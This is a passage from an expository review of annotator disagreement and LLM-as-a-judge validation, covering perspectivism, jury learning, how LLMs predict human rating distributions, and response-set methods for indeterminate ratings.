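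*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that dropped cross-entropy after earlier research found that it behaves counterintuitively. The organizers used Manhattan distance for unordered categories and Wasserstein distance for ordered scales. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of ratings that would have to move by how far they would move. If every person rates a summary 2 out of 5, a judge that gives it 3 is at a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a judge that gives it 5 is at a distance of 3. The two judges would do equally badly on Manhattan distance or cross-entropy.

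All these measures compare totals, so a judge that answered (0.6, 0.4) for both comment A and comment B would get a perfect score without any information about the age divide.

### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters is information and should not be removed as noise. Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*, where they proposed a theory called "crowd truth". In this theory, many people annotate the same sentence, and their annotations together show how subjective it is and which interpretations are reasonable.

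A record of who disagreed is useful even if one side is wrong. Keeping individual labels therefore doesn't require accepting the claim on which Aroyo and Welty based the theory, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and is most closely related to agreement and consensus. That claim goes too far, because if consensus settled the truth, a mistake would become correct once enough raters made it.

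In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that labels can vary because people disagree, because the task is subjective or because several answers are plausible, and that this variation affects data, modeling and evaluation. She also compiled a list of public datasets that keep each rater's labels. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap", in which researchers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

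Perspectivism fits descriptive annotation better than prescriptive annotation, where disagreement is a problem to fix. But even in descriptive annotation, keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. On contested items in Civil Comments, each rating has an 18% chance of differing from the rater's usual view. At that rate, if five raters all held the same view, two or more of their ratings would still differ from it 22% of the time, and the soft label would show a disagreement that doesn't exist. Raters probably depart from their usual view less often on clearer comments.

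One defense against slips is to count an item as contested only if several people dissent. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) kept only items with more than three ratings and required at least two dissenters. This removes many slips, but the 22% figure suggests some would get through.

Asking the raters is more reliable. Leonardelli and colleagues describe VariErr, a dataset for which four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. In a second round, the same people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations and its label were valid. A label rejected in the second round by the rater who gave it is probably a slip, while one that the others accept is probably a legitimate reading. The drawback is the extra work, since the second round took 7,732 more judgments.

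### Predicting raters, clusters and juries

With individual labels, developers can train a model to predict what each rater would say. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) argues that majority labels can underrepresent minorities and contradict one another. For example, two strict raters and one lenient rater might rate one comment, while one strict and two lenient raters rate a nearly identical comment. The first comment gets the label "toxic" and the second "not toxic", although every rater was consistent. A model trained on the individual labels can learn that some raters are strict, instead of having to fit two contradictory majority labels.

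One option is to train a separate model for each rater. Training a single model with a separate output for each rater takes less compute. If the user needs one label, a majority vote over the predicted ratings can provide it, and the spread of those ratings gives an estimate of how much raters disagree about the item.

Either way, the developer needs enough ratings from each person to learn that person's standards. More than 8,000 people contributed to Civil Comments (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Majority Voting*). In GoEmotions, a collection of posts labeled for emotion, some of the 82 raters labeled as few as 3 posts, which is too few to learn much from, and others labeled as many as 4,800.

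Belay and colleagues therefore cluster raters by how they rate. For each pair of raters, they usually compute Cohen's kappa on the items both have rated and subtract it from 1 to get a distance. An algorithm then groups raters who are close together, and each cluster gets its own majority label for each item. The method needs only anonymous rater IDs, so it doesn't assume that people of the same age or ethnicity think alike.

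They compared clusters with individual raters on 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. In one version, they trained a separate model for each cluster or each rater and combined the predictions by vote. Clusters did better than individual raters on 11 of the 15 datasets, and better than a model trained on majority labels, also on 11 of the 15.

Some of these wins over the majority-label model mean little, because that model probably learned almost nothing. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, clusters scored 51.4 and the majority-label model scored 23.5 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and runs from 0 to 100. A model that labelled every text "negative" would score about 23.7. The same problem affects the datasets on sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese and hate speech in English. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against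 the majority label, which tests whether clusters help to predict the majority. The minority's view could disappear in the final vote without lowering the score.

Many decisions still need one answer, such as whether a site keeps or removes a comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person in charge decide openly whose votes should count, by allocating the seats on a jury to people with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each of them would rate the comment and averages the predictions for each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages.

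The choice of jurors can reverse the verdict. Suppose the system predicts that younger and older people would vote on comments A and B at the same rates as before. On a 12-person jury with six seats for each age group, the expected share of "toxic" votes on comment B is 0.6. With three younger and nine older jurors, it is (3 × 1 + 9 × 0.2) / 12, or 0.4, and the comment stays up. The expected share for comment A is 0.6 whatever the mix of age groups.

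A jury's decision still isn't neutral, because someone has to justify how the seats are allocated, for instance by arguing that people whom a comment targets should have more of them. An ordinary majority label also depends on who happened to be rating that day, but nobody has to justify that selection. A bigger weakness is that the system only predicts how the jurors would rate. If it predicts a group's ratings badly, giving that group more seats gives more weight to the system's errors.

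Members of a group also disagree with one another. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, give the example of a Reddit comment that mocks women's studies. Raters under 30 gave it the highest offensiveness score, 5, and most raters aged 50 or over gave it a 1, but one person in their early fifties also gave it a 5. A single label for each age group would erase such differences. Jury learning can preserve them because it predicts how individual raters would label an item and samples from those raters.

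### How well LLMs reproduce human disagreement

An LLM could make this much cheaper if it could predict how a varied group of people would rate an item. One idea is to use the judge's uncertainty. Before it writes a score, an LLM assigns a probability to each possible score, and a wide spread might indicate that people would disagree.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the spread of GPT-4o's scores correlated only weakly with the spread of human judgments. On 961 items from MT-Bench, in which several people had compared two chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the prompt. On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, it was 0.36 for correctness, 0.24 for helpfulness and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

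Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring narrowed the spread of its scores. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers one at a time, the standard deviation fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but a more basic problem is that a judge can be sure of its own rating and still predict that people will split. Ni and colleagues make a related point that when 60% of raters choose a label, a model that is 100% confident in it has the majority label right, but its confidence gives no information about the other 40%.

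Ni and colleagues therefore prompted models to consider possible disagreement, and compared two ways of getting a distribution. In one, the model directly estimated the share of people who would choose a label. In the other, the model predicted the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted the answers. On the most contested items, the direct estimate was more accurate in 98% of matched comparisons. Repeated answers were better for predicting the majority label.

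They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The main question was whether reasoning helps, and it did for ordinary chat models. In 70% of comparisons on contested items, where between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, these models came closer to the human split when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

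Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as math and code, did worse. These reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, beat comparable chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons on contested items, and forcing them to think longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read the output on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model's output took people's different backgrounds into account.

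Even the chat models were not very accurate. Without examples in the prompt, those that reasoned step by step misjudged the human share on contested items by an average of 19 to 24 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Always answering "50%" would have given an error of at most 17 points on any of these items. That strategy would fail on items where people agree, but the comparison shows that the models often didn't recognize contested items. A small language model trained on thousands of human ratings was off by only 9 to 15 points on four of the five datasets, but by 25 on hate speech.

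Larger models are not always better at matching the distribution of human ratings. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed. On whether a post was intolerant, a question that often divided the raters, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13 from the human ratings, while the 27-billion-parameter version had 0.22. Some of the difference may come from the method, because each model answered only five times per post, and Ni and colleagues' results suggest that repeated answers are a poor way to measure a model's distribution.

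A model predicts a person's ratings better when it is given their earlier ratings. In the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, 15 teams predicted soft labels, individual ratings or both on four datasets. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, put as many of a rater's earlier ratings as possible into the prompt, asked an LLM to predict that person's next rating and combined the predictions into a soft label. The earlier ratings greatly improved its accuracy, while facts such as age and gender made almost no difference. Some smaller models in the competition did benefit from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity.

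Results varied with the dataset. The irony dataset had 506 raters, and Opt-ICL predicted 71% of their individual ratings correctly, compared with 68% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. On a dataset about whether two questions mean the same thing, the same four people rated all 500 items and explained their ratings. The best system had an average error of 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for guessing the most common label. However, everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can predict a new person's ratings.

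Newer models still have trouble with groups. Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on how offensive people find Reddit comments and how polite they find emails. The aim was to estimate the average rating in each of three age groups, with a confidence interval. They repeated each estimate 20 times and counted how often the interval contained the group's actual average:

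| Method, with GPT-5.2 | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 11.7% | 88.3% |
| Told to answer as a member of the group | 13.3% | 93.3% |
| Shown a few rated examples | 53.3% | 91.7% |
| Corrected with a random sample of human ratings | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Telling the model to adopt a group's perspective hardly helped with rating offensiveness. For raters aged 35 to 49, the interval never contained the actual average. Across the eight models, this kind of prompt gave the least consistent results and was often the worst of the three.

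The correction in the last row uses people to measure the LLM's error. The LLM rates everything, and people from each group rate a sample. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the LLM's ratings from the human ratings on that sample and adds the average difference to the LLM's overall average. If the LLM's average for older raters is 2.4, and older people rate the sampled comments 0.7 lower on average than the LLM did, the corrected estimate is 1.7. Mehrotra and colleagues used 200 human ratings for each task.

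On offensiveness, directing more of the human effort to groups that the LLM predicted badly reduced the error for raters aged 50 and over from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the average error across the age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. Random sampling was the better choice unless accuracy for the hardest group to predict mattered most.

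## When one rater finds several ratings reasonable

Some of the 12 people who rated the example comment "toxic" may have thought that "not toxic" was reasonable too, but the task required them to pick one rating, so even a record of all 20 votes wouldn't show this. Researchers call this format forced choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early version of their paper on rating indeterminacy, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forced choice can lead evaluators to select the wrong LLM judge. They propose instead asking each rater for a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable.

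Guerdan and colleagues used a similar idea in their 2024 framework, but there each item had one set of valid responses for all raters. In the 2025 model, each rater has their own response set, so raters can disagree about which ratings are reasonable as well as which one is best.

### From response sets to votes

When the possible ratings are "toxic" and "not toxic", a person's response set can be only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. If 6 of 20 people accept only "toxic", 8 accept only "not toxic" and 6 accept both, the model's vector of shares is θ = (0.30, 0.40, 0.30).

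In a forced choice, the six people who accept both ratings have to pick one. Suppose all six say "toxic", perhaps because they would rather be safe. A matrix called F records how each response set turns into a vote:

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of saying "toxic" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of saying "not toxic" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

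Multiplying F by θ gives O, the share of votes for each rating:

O = F × θ

share saying "toxic" = 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.60

share saying "not toxic" = 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.40

The result is the familiar 12-to-8 split.

To find how many people accept each rating, the model counts each person once for every rating in their response set. Twelve people accept "toxic" (6 + 6) and 14 accept "not toxic" (8 + 6), so the shares are 0.60 and 0.70. They add up to more than 1 because six people count toward both. Guerdan and colleagues call this pair the multi-label vector and write it as Ω.

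Finally, whoever uses the ratings sets a threshold, τ, and counts an item as toxic if the share of raters who accept "toxic" is at least τ. This comment counts as toxic if τ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. The user can also apply the threshold to the other rating, for example by keeping every comment that at least half of the raters would accept as "not toxic".

### Three groups with the same votes

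Other groups of 20 would also vote 12 to 8. In the table, nobody in the "firm" group accepts both ratings. In the "even" group, the people who accept both split evenly when they have to choose. In the "cautious" group, which is the one from the calculation above, the people who accept both all say "toxic".

| | Firm group | Even group | Cautious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 12 | 9 | 6 |
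| Accept only "not toxic" | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Accept both | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Votes, "toxic" to "not toxic" | 12 to 8 | 12 to 8 | 12 to 8 |
| Share accepting "toxic" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Share accepting "not toxic" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In the cautious group, "not toxic" loses the vote even though only 6 of the 20 people would object to it, compared with 8 who would object to "toxic". In the firm group, 12 people would object to "not toxic", and the vote represents everyone's view accurately.

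These differences can change whether a site removes the comment. A site that keeps a comment when at least half of the raters accept "not toxic" would remove it in the firm group and keep it in the other two. A site that removes a comment when 70% accept "toxic" would remove it only in the even group. An evaluator who has only the votes can't tell which group produced them, because all three groups have the same soft label, (0.6, 0.4).

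### Why more votes don't help

Guerdan and colleagues show that this problem is general. They call a task fully specified when every response set has its own permitted answer, and they prove that an evaluator can work out the distribution of response sets from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified. The toxicity task is not, because it has three response sets and only two answers. The theorem assumes that raters make no errors, so carelessness doesn't cause the problem.

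A small calculation shows why. Suppose the evaluator somehow knows that people who accept both ratings split evenly between them. Let x be the share of people who accept both. The other two shares must then be

accept only "toxic" = 0.6 − x/2

accept only "not toxic" = 0.4 − x/2

Every value of x from 0 to 0.8 fits the vote. If x is 0, the raters are the firm group, and if x is 0.3, they are the even group. If x is 0.8, 16 people accept both ratings, 4 accept only "toxic" and nobody accepts only "not toxic". A vote of 1,200 to 800 would allow the same range.

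In practice, the evaluator also doesn't know how people choose between two acceptable ratings, so the 12-to-8 vote could have come from the cautious group too. If nobody makes a mistake, the vote shows only that at least 60% of these people accept "toxic" and at least 40% accept "not toxic". Either share could be as high as 100%.

The obvious solution is to add a third answer, "both ratings are reasonable", and tell people to use it whenever they accept both. The firm group would then answer 12, 8 and 0, the even group 9, 5 and 6, and the cautious group 6, 8 and 6. The new answer needs a clear definition. "Hard to Say" in Civil Comments works less well, because a person might choose it when they don't understand the comment. Guerdan and colleagues put such answers into a "No/Unsure" category in their experiments, so their data no longer separated doubt from a plain "no".

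A tie-breaking rule is an easier partial solution. If raters are told to say "not toxic" whenever both ratings are reasonable, the firm group still votes 12 to 8, but the even group votes 9 to 11 and the cautious group 6 to 14. The number of votes for "not toxic" now equals the number of people who accept that rating. The share who accept "toxic" remains unknown, but site operators don't need it if they only want to know whether a comment is tolerable.

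### A judge that matches the votes but not the response sets

An LLM judge can also have response sets. An evaluator asks it several times which ratings are reasonable and counts how often it includes each one. Suppose the cautious group is the human reference, and two judges rate the comment repeatedly in both formats:

| | Says "toxic" | Says "not toxic" | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" |
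|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Judge X | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Judge Y | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Judge X matches the human votes perfectly but never accepts both ratings at once. Judge Y has the same response sets as the people and differs from them only when it accepts both ratings. It then picks each rating half of the time, while the people always say "toxic".

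X scores better than Y under standard validation. X's most common answer is the majority label, and its KL divergence from the human votes is zero. Y's most common answer is "not toxic", which counts as an error. But if a site keeps comments when half of the raters accept "not toxic" as a rating, Y would make the same decision as the human raters, and X would wrongly remove the comment.

Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the acceptance shares instead. For each rating, they square the difference between the human share and the judge's share, then add the squares and average the totals over all items. They call this the mean squared error. On this comment, Judge X scores (0.60 − 0.60)² + (0.70 − 0.40)² = 0.09, and Judge Y scores 0, the best possible score.

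They also prove that two measures are guaranteed to rank judges in the same order only if one always improves when the other does. Measures based on votes and measures based on response sets don't have this relationship, so for some combinations of people and judges, they will rank the judges in opposite orders. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real models and tasks, which the experiments were meant to measure.

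### Eleven tasks and nine judges

Of the 11 rating tasks in the experiments, one was about toxicity in Civil Comments and three were about inference between sentences, such as whether a statement follows from a context. Five were about summaries (relevance, coherence, fluency and two tests of factual accuracy), and two were about replies in a conversation. The researchers used up to 200 items for each task, and most tasks had between 3 and 100 human ratings per item. For Civil Comments, they deliberately picked comments with low rater agreement.

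The August 2025 version of the paper tested eight judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Large, Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.3 70B. The final version, which Guerdan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, tested nine, including OpenAI's o3-mini. These models came out between 2023 and early 2025 and are well out of date, so their ranking no longer matters. The argument about forced choice doesn't depend on how capable a judge is, but the size of the effect might.

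Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The forced-choice prompt asked for "the ONE option that best applies", and the response-set prompt asked for "ALL options that could reasonably apply". The human ratings came from existing forced-choice datasets, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets.

They did this with a number called β, the probability that a person who chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one. "Positive" here means that the item has the property in question, such as toxicity or fluency. If β is 0.3, then 30% of the people who voted "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". For the example comment, the share accepting "toxic" would be

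0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72

Since nobody knew the true β for people, Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values, which they took from the judges' own answers.

For each measure of agreement, they then selected the judge that scored best and tested it on two tasks. The first was content filtering, where they counted how often the judge's ratings led to the same decision as the human ratings. The second was estimating prevalence, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are toxic, where they measured how far the judge's estimate was from the human one. For each task, they compared the selected judge with the best one available.

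### What the judges did

The judges resolved indeterminacy in very different ways. On the fluency of summaries, the estimated β ranged from 0.10 for one judge to 0.53 for another. When the first judge answered "not fluent", it would also have accepted "fluent" about one time in ten, while the other would have accepted it more than half the time. This is the best-supported finding in the paper, because the judges actually answered in both formats. The judges differ, so they can't all resolve such cases as people do, but the finding doesn't show which judge comes closest.

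Part of the difference may come from the prompts, nearly all of which listed the positive option first. LLMs can be sensitive to the order of options, and Guerdan and colleagues did not test whether changing the order would change the results.

Selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices often led to a poor choice. In the final version, the selected judge performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by the response-set measure. The worst case was 30% in the version with eight judges and 34% in the earliest version, which tested five judges on Civil Comments alone. On one of the inference tasks, however, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also gave the best prevalence estimate.

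The results were much worse on the fluency task. By one version of KL divergence, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error, so an evaluator could report that 80% of a model's summaries were fluent when people would have said 52%. In an example that Guerdan and colleagues include in both the final version of their paper and their software guide, the standard method ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth.

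How much an evaluator loses also depends on β, the rate at which human raters who chose a negative rating would also accept a positive one. Selecting a judge with a single-label measure, such as Cohen's kappa, led to worse choices even when β was small. KL divergence from the human votes to the judge's did almost as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. When β is small, an evaluator who keeps the distribution of votes has little to gain from response sets.

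A separate simulation with 50 artificial judges helps explain the cause. The researchers varied whether people and judges favored the same rating when two ratings seemed reasonable. When both groups favored the same one, the usual measures selected good judges, even though many items were indeterminate. When they favored different ones, measures based on a single label performed badly. Indeterminacy therefore does little harm to the choice of judge unless people and judges resolve it differently.

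The same simulation suggests that fully specifying a task saves money. The evaluator chose equally good judges with one rating per item on a fully specified task as with three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

All these experiments compare judges with one another. Testing whether the best judge is as reliable as a person requires a held-out human baseline, such as the one in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026).

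### Repairing old data with 100 paired ratings

Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, and collecting all the ratings again would be expensive. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting a few paired ratings, in which the same person gives both a forced choice and a response set for an item. The evaluator uses these pairs to estimate how often each forced choice occurs with each response set, then applies these estimates to the rest of the data.

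If an evaluator collects 100 paired ratings with 40 "not toxic" votes, and 12 of those 40 raters would also have accepted "toxic", the estimate of β is 12 / 40, or 0.3. For the comment with the 12-to-8 split, the estimated share accepting "toxic" is again 0.72. With only 40 answers, β could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.44, which puts the share between 0.66 and 0.78. That range is narrow enough to show that the share exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but not to show whether it exceeds 0.75.

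In the experiments, this method selected judges almost as good as those selected with complete knowledge of the response sets. The main text reports 100 paired ratings, though an appendix describes a sample of 200.

The test was easier than a real application would be. All the human responses, including the paired ratings, were simulated, and β was the same for every item in a task, as the method assumes. In real data, β varies between items. If half of the "not toxic" votes are on friendly comments, where none of the voters would also accept "toxic", and half are on contested ones, where 60% would, the average is still 0.3. But the correct share for the example comment, which is contested, would be 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, so a site using the average with a threshold of 0.8 would make the wrong decision about it. An evaluator could reduce this problem by collecting paired ratings only on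 contested items, or by estimating β separately for clear and contested ones.

With paired ratings, a person who has just voted "toxic" may be reluctant to admit that "not toxic" was reasonable too. Leaving some time between the two questions would help, but the person might change their mind for other reasons in the meantime.

### Simulated people

The experiments' biggest weakness is that they contain no human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues show what would happen if people behaved in certain ways, and the 31% loss depends on those assumptions.

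The simulation also covers only one direction. Everyone who voted "toxic" accepts only "toxic", and only people who voted "not toxic" may accept both ratings. The share of people accepting "not toxic" can therefore never be higher than the share who voted for it. The even and cautious groups could not occur in this simulation, because both contain people who vote "toxic" and would also accept "not toxic". The simulation thus leaves out the most striking case, in which more people accept the losing rating than the winning one. With flexibility in both directions, the usual measures might do worse than the paper reports, or they might do better if people resolve doubts in much the same way as the judges.

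Researchers can collect response sets from people. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), at least ten people rated each of 122 pairs of sentences. They judged whether the second sentence was likely to be true given the first, could choose several labels if they felt uncertain, and explained each choice. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), 37 linguistics students chose a set of labels for each sentence pair. A student who chose more than one label had to rewrite the example so that each label clearly fit one version. The final collection has 1,503 examples.

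Fifty of the 122 pairs also appear in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), which has 100 forced choices for each pair and is the source of the human ratings in three of the 11 tasks. Its instructions for people who felt uncertain were to "just choose the best category". A researcher could get a first estimate of how people's votes relate to their response sets by comparing the share who chose a label there with the share who accepted it in the newer data. Different people gave the two kinds of rating, so the comparison wouldn't reveal β for individuals, but it would show how much more often people accept a label than choose it.

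The comparison would also depend on what "accept" means. A person who ticks two labels out of uncertainty may believe only one is right but not know which. The linguistics students had to find two distinct readings, which is a good test for ambiguity but excludes comments that are only borderline. Under several of the prompts, LLM judges had to give all ratings that fit "different plausible interpretations of the rating criteria", so a judge might include a rating that it would reject on its own reading. The same person could give a different response set under each of these three meanings.

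"Reasonable" is also a vague word. A generous rater might accept both ratings for half of all comments, while a strict one might accept both only when the two seem equally good. With response sets, raters don't have to choose between two acceptable ratings, but they still have to decide how good a rating must be to be acceptable.

### Do all raters resolve doubts in the same way?

Under the model's assumptions, people with the same response set for an item are equally likely to give any particular rating. For example, two people who accept both ratings have the same chance of saying "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, and it probably doesn't. A moderator who has dealt with a lot of harassment may say "toxic" whenever in doubt, while someone who worries about censorship may do the opposite.

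The assumption does little harm for a single group of raters, because the entries in F can be averages over the group. If three of the six people who accept both ratings always say "toxic" and the other three always say "not toxic", the entries are 0.5 and 0.5, and F gives the correct vote totals. The assumption causes problems when an evaluator estimates the relationship from one group and applies it to another. If the paired ratings come mostly from people who say "toxic" when in doubt, few of the "not toxic" voters in that sample will also accept "toxic". The estimate of β will then be too low for raters who tend to say "not toxic" when in doubt.

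The full model also includes a second matrix, which records how often careless raters leave out a rating they would normally accept or include one they wouldn't. In the simulation with artificial judges, such errors had little effect on which judge came out best, and Guerdan and colleagues conclude that even hasty response sets are useful for choosing a judge. But they built the artificial judges by adding random variation to the human response sets, so the judges' differences were unrelated to the raters' mistakes. If people often miss a coded insult, a judge that also misses it will look better than one that notices it.

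### Votes or acceptance?

The two tasks in the experiments favor the response-set measure. Filtering decisions and prevalence estimates both start from the share of people who accept the positive rating, and the measure compares judges with people on the same kind of share, so it should predict success better than a measure based on votes. The comparison still shows how large the difference can be, but it assumes that decisions should depend on which ratings people accept.

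A site that acts on majority votes, by contrast, will remove the comment if the cautious group votes 12 to 8 for "toxic", and Judge X will serve that site better than Judge Y.

There is a case for this policy. The six people who accept both ratings may have said "toxic" because they thought it fit better, and their response sets don't show that preference, since they include good fits and barely tolerable ones alike. Elections have a similar trade-off. Under plurality voting, people name only their favorite candidate, while under approval voting, they mark every candidate they can accept without saying which they prefer. The two systems can elect different people.

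However, a forced choice records a preference only if the person has one. If the six people think both ratings fit equally well, they may pick "toxic" because it comes first on the screen or because missing a toxic comment seems worse than removing a harmless one. The second reason is a judgment about consequences, which the site's operator is usually better placed to make. Asking for both a response set and the best rating within it would separate these cases, but would require an extra question.

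Guerdan and colleagues argue that the person who uses the ratings should decide how to resolve indeterminate items, because forced choice hides the uncertainty without removing it. Each rater still resolves the doubtful cases, but by a rule that the evaluator never sees and that may differ between people and models. With response sets, the operator chooses τ openly, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy choice.

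Different sites can also apply their own thresholds to the same response sets. If raters had tried to guess the right level of caution, their votes would not suit both a children's site and a political forum.

A company can abuse the freedom to set a threshold. Suppose it tests its chatbot on 100 hostile prompts, and 75% of raters accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating for each reply. The toxicity rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.7 and zero at 0.8. If the company chooses the threshold after seeing the ratings, it can report either figure. It should fix the threshold in advance or publish the results for several thresholds.

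### Recommendations for evaluators

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, depending on what the evaluator can still change:

| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can rewrite the task | Fully specify it, so that raters know what to do when several ratings are reasonable |
| Full specification isn't possible | Collect response sets and compare the shares of people and judges who accept each rating |
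| Forced-choice ratings already exist | Collect a small set of paired ratings and estimate the acceptance shares |
| Forced-choice ratings are all there is | Compare the distributions of votes, not just the majority labels |

Rewriting the task has the strongest support, since it follows from the theorem and doesn't depend on simulated people. It is also easy when there are only two ratings, but five ratings produce 31 possible response sets, too many to give each its own answer. Guerdan and colleagues had this problem with the summaries, which people had rated from 1 to 5, so they reduced the scale to two ratings by counting 4 and 5 as positive. Their framework doesn't cover continuous scales, such as a score from 1 to 100.

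Asking an LLM judge for a response set instead of a single rating takes no extra work, because only the prompt changes. For people, the time depends on the task. Ticking both boxes may be quicker than deciding a hard yes-or-no question, but considering each of ten options separately takes longer than picking one. Guerdan and colleagues did not measure either effect.

The advice for evaluators who have only forced choices is inconsistent. The main text of the August 2025 version recommends KL divergence from the human votes to the judge's, but a caption in the appendix describes the opposite direction as the reliable one. The software guide recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is probably the safest choice because it has the same value in both directions and is never infinite.

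The guide also suggests repeating the analysis with different values of β to see whether the ranking of the judges changes. The same check works for individual decisions. For the example comment, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increases the share accepting "toxic" from 0.6 to 0.8. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the comment at any β in that range, so it doesn't need response sets here. With a threshold of 0.75, the decision changes once β reaches 0.375, and the site would have to ask some of its raters what else they would have accepted.

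## What it means to follow the majority or to rate independently

However an evaluator records human ratings, an LLM judge also needs an aim.

### Three aims

Let P(r) be the share of raters in some population who would give an item the rating r. A majority-tracking judge tries to output the rating with the largest P(r). A distribution-predicting judge tries to output P(r) for every possible rating r. An independent rater tries to find the rating that best fits the rubric, and P(r) doesn't affect whether its answer is correct.

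| Aim | Answer for the 12-to-8 comment | What would make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Track the majority | "Toxic" | Most raters would say "not toxic" |
| Predict the distribution | 0.6 toxic, 0.4 not toxic | The shares are different |
| Rate independently | "Not toxic", if the judge finds the comment blunt but not bad enough to make anyone leave | The judge misread the comment or misapplied the definition |

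Predicting a majority or a distribution of ratings requires choosing a population of raters, and that choice can greatly change the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. Random noise among the crowd workers doesn't explain the gap, because their pooled ratings were reliable.

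Even within a fixed population of raters, predicting the majority label and predicting the distribution of labels seem to take different skills. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of settings, but estimated the split on contested items better in only 57%. When the prompt asked for the most likely human label, reasoning models beat comparable chat models at predicting the majority label in 62.5% of comparisons, although they were poor at estimating splits.

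A judge could also use votes to infer a hidden true label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes this from matching the human distribution. Someone who assumes that each comment has one true label might give more weight to reliable raters and conclude that a comment is not toxic even though the raters voted 12 to 8 for "toxic". That conclusion goes against the majority but is still based on the votes, not the rubric.

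A judge that rates independently under the Civil Comments definition of toxicity still has to consider whether a comment would drive participants away, but it doesn't have to consider how other raters would label the comment. It can also learn from those raters. If it discovers that 12 of them said "toxic" because they recognized a coded insult, it should reconsider its rating, since the insult is a reason to call the comment toxic under the rubric. A judge that follows the majority should say "toxic" whatever their reasons were.

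### Three senses of independence

"Independent" can mean that a rater hasn't seen other people's ratings, isn't trying to guess them, or doesn't share their errors. A rater can be independent in one of these ways and not in the others.

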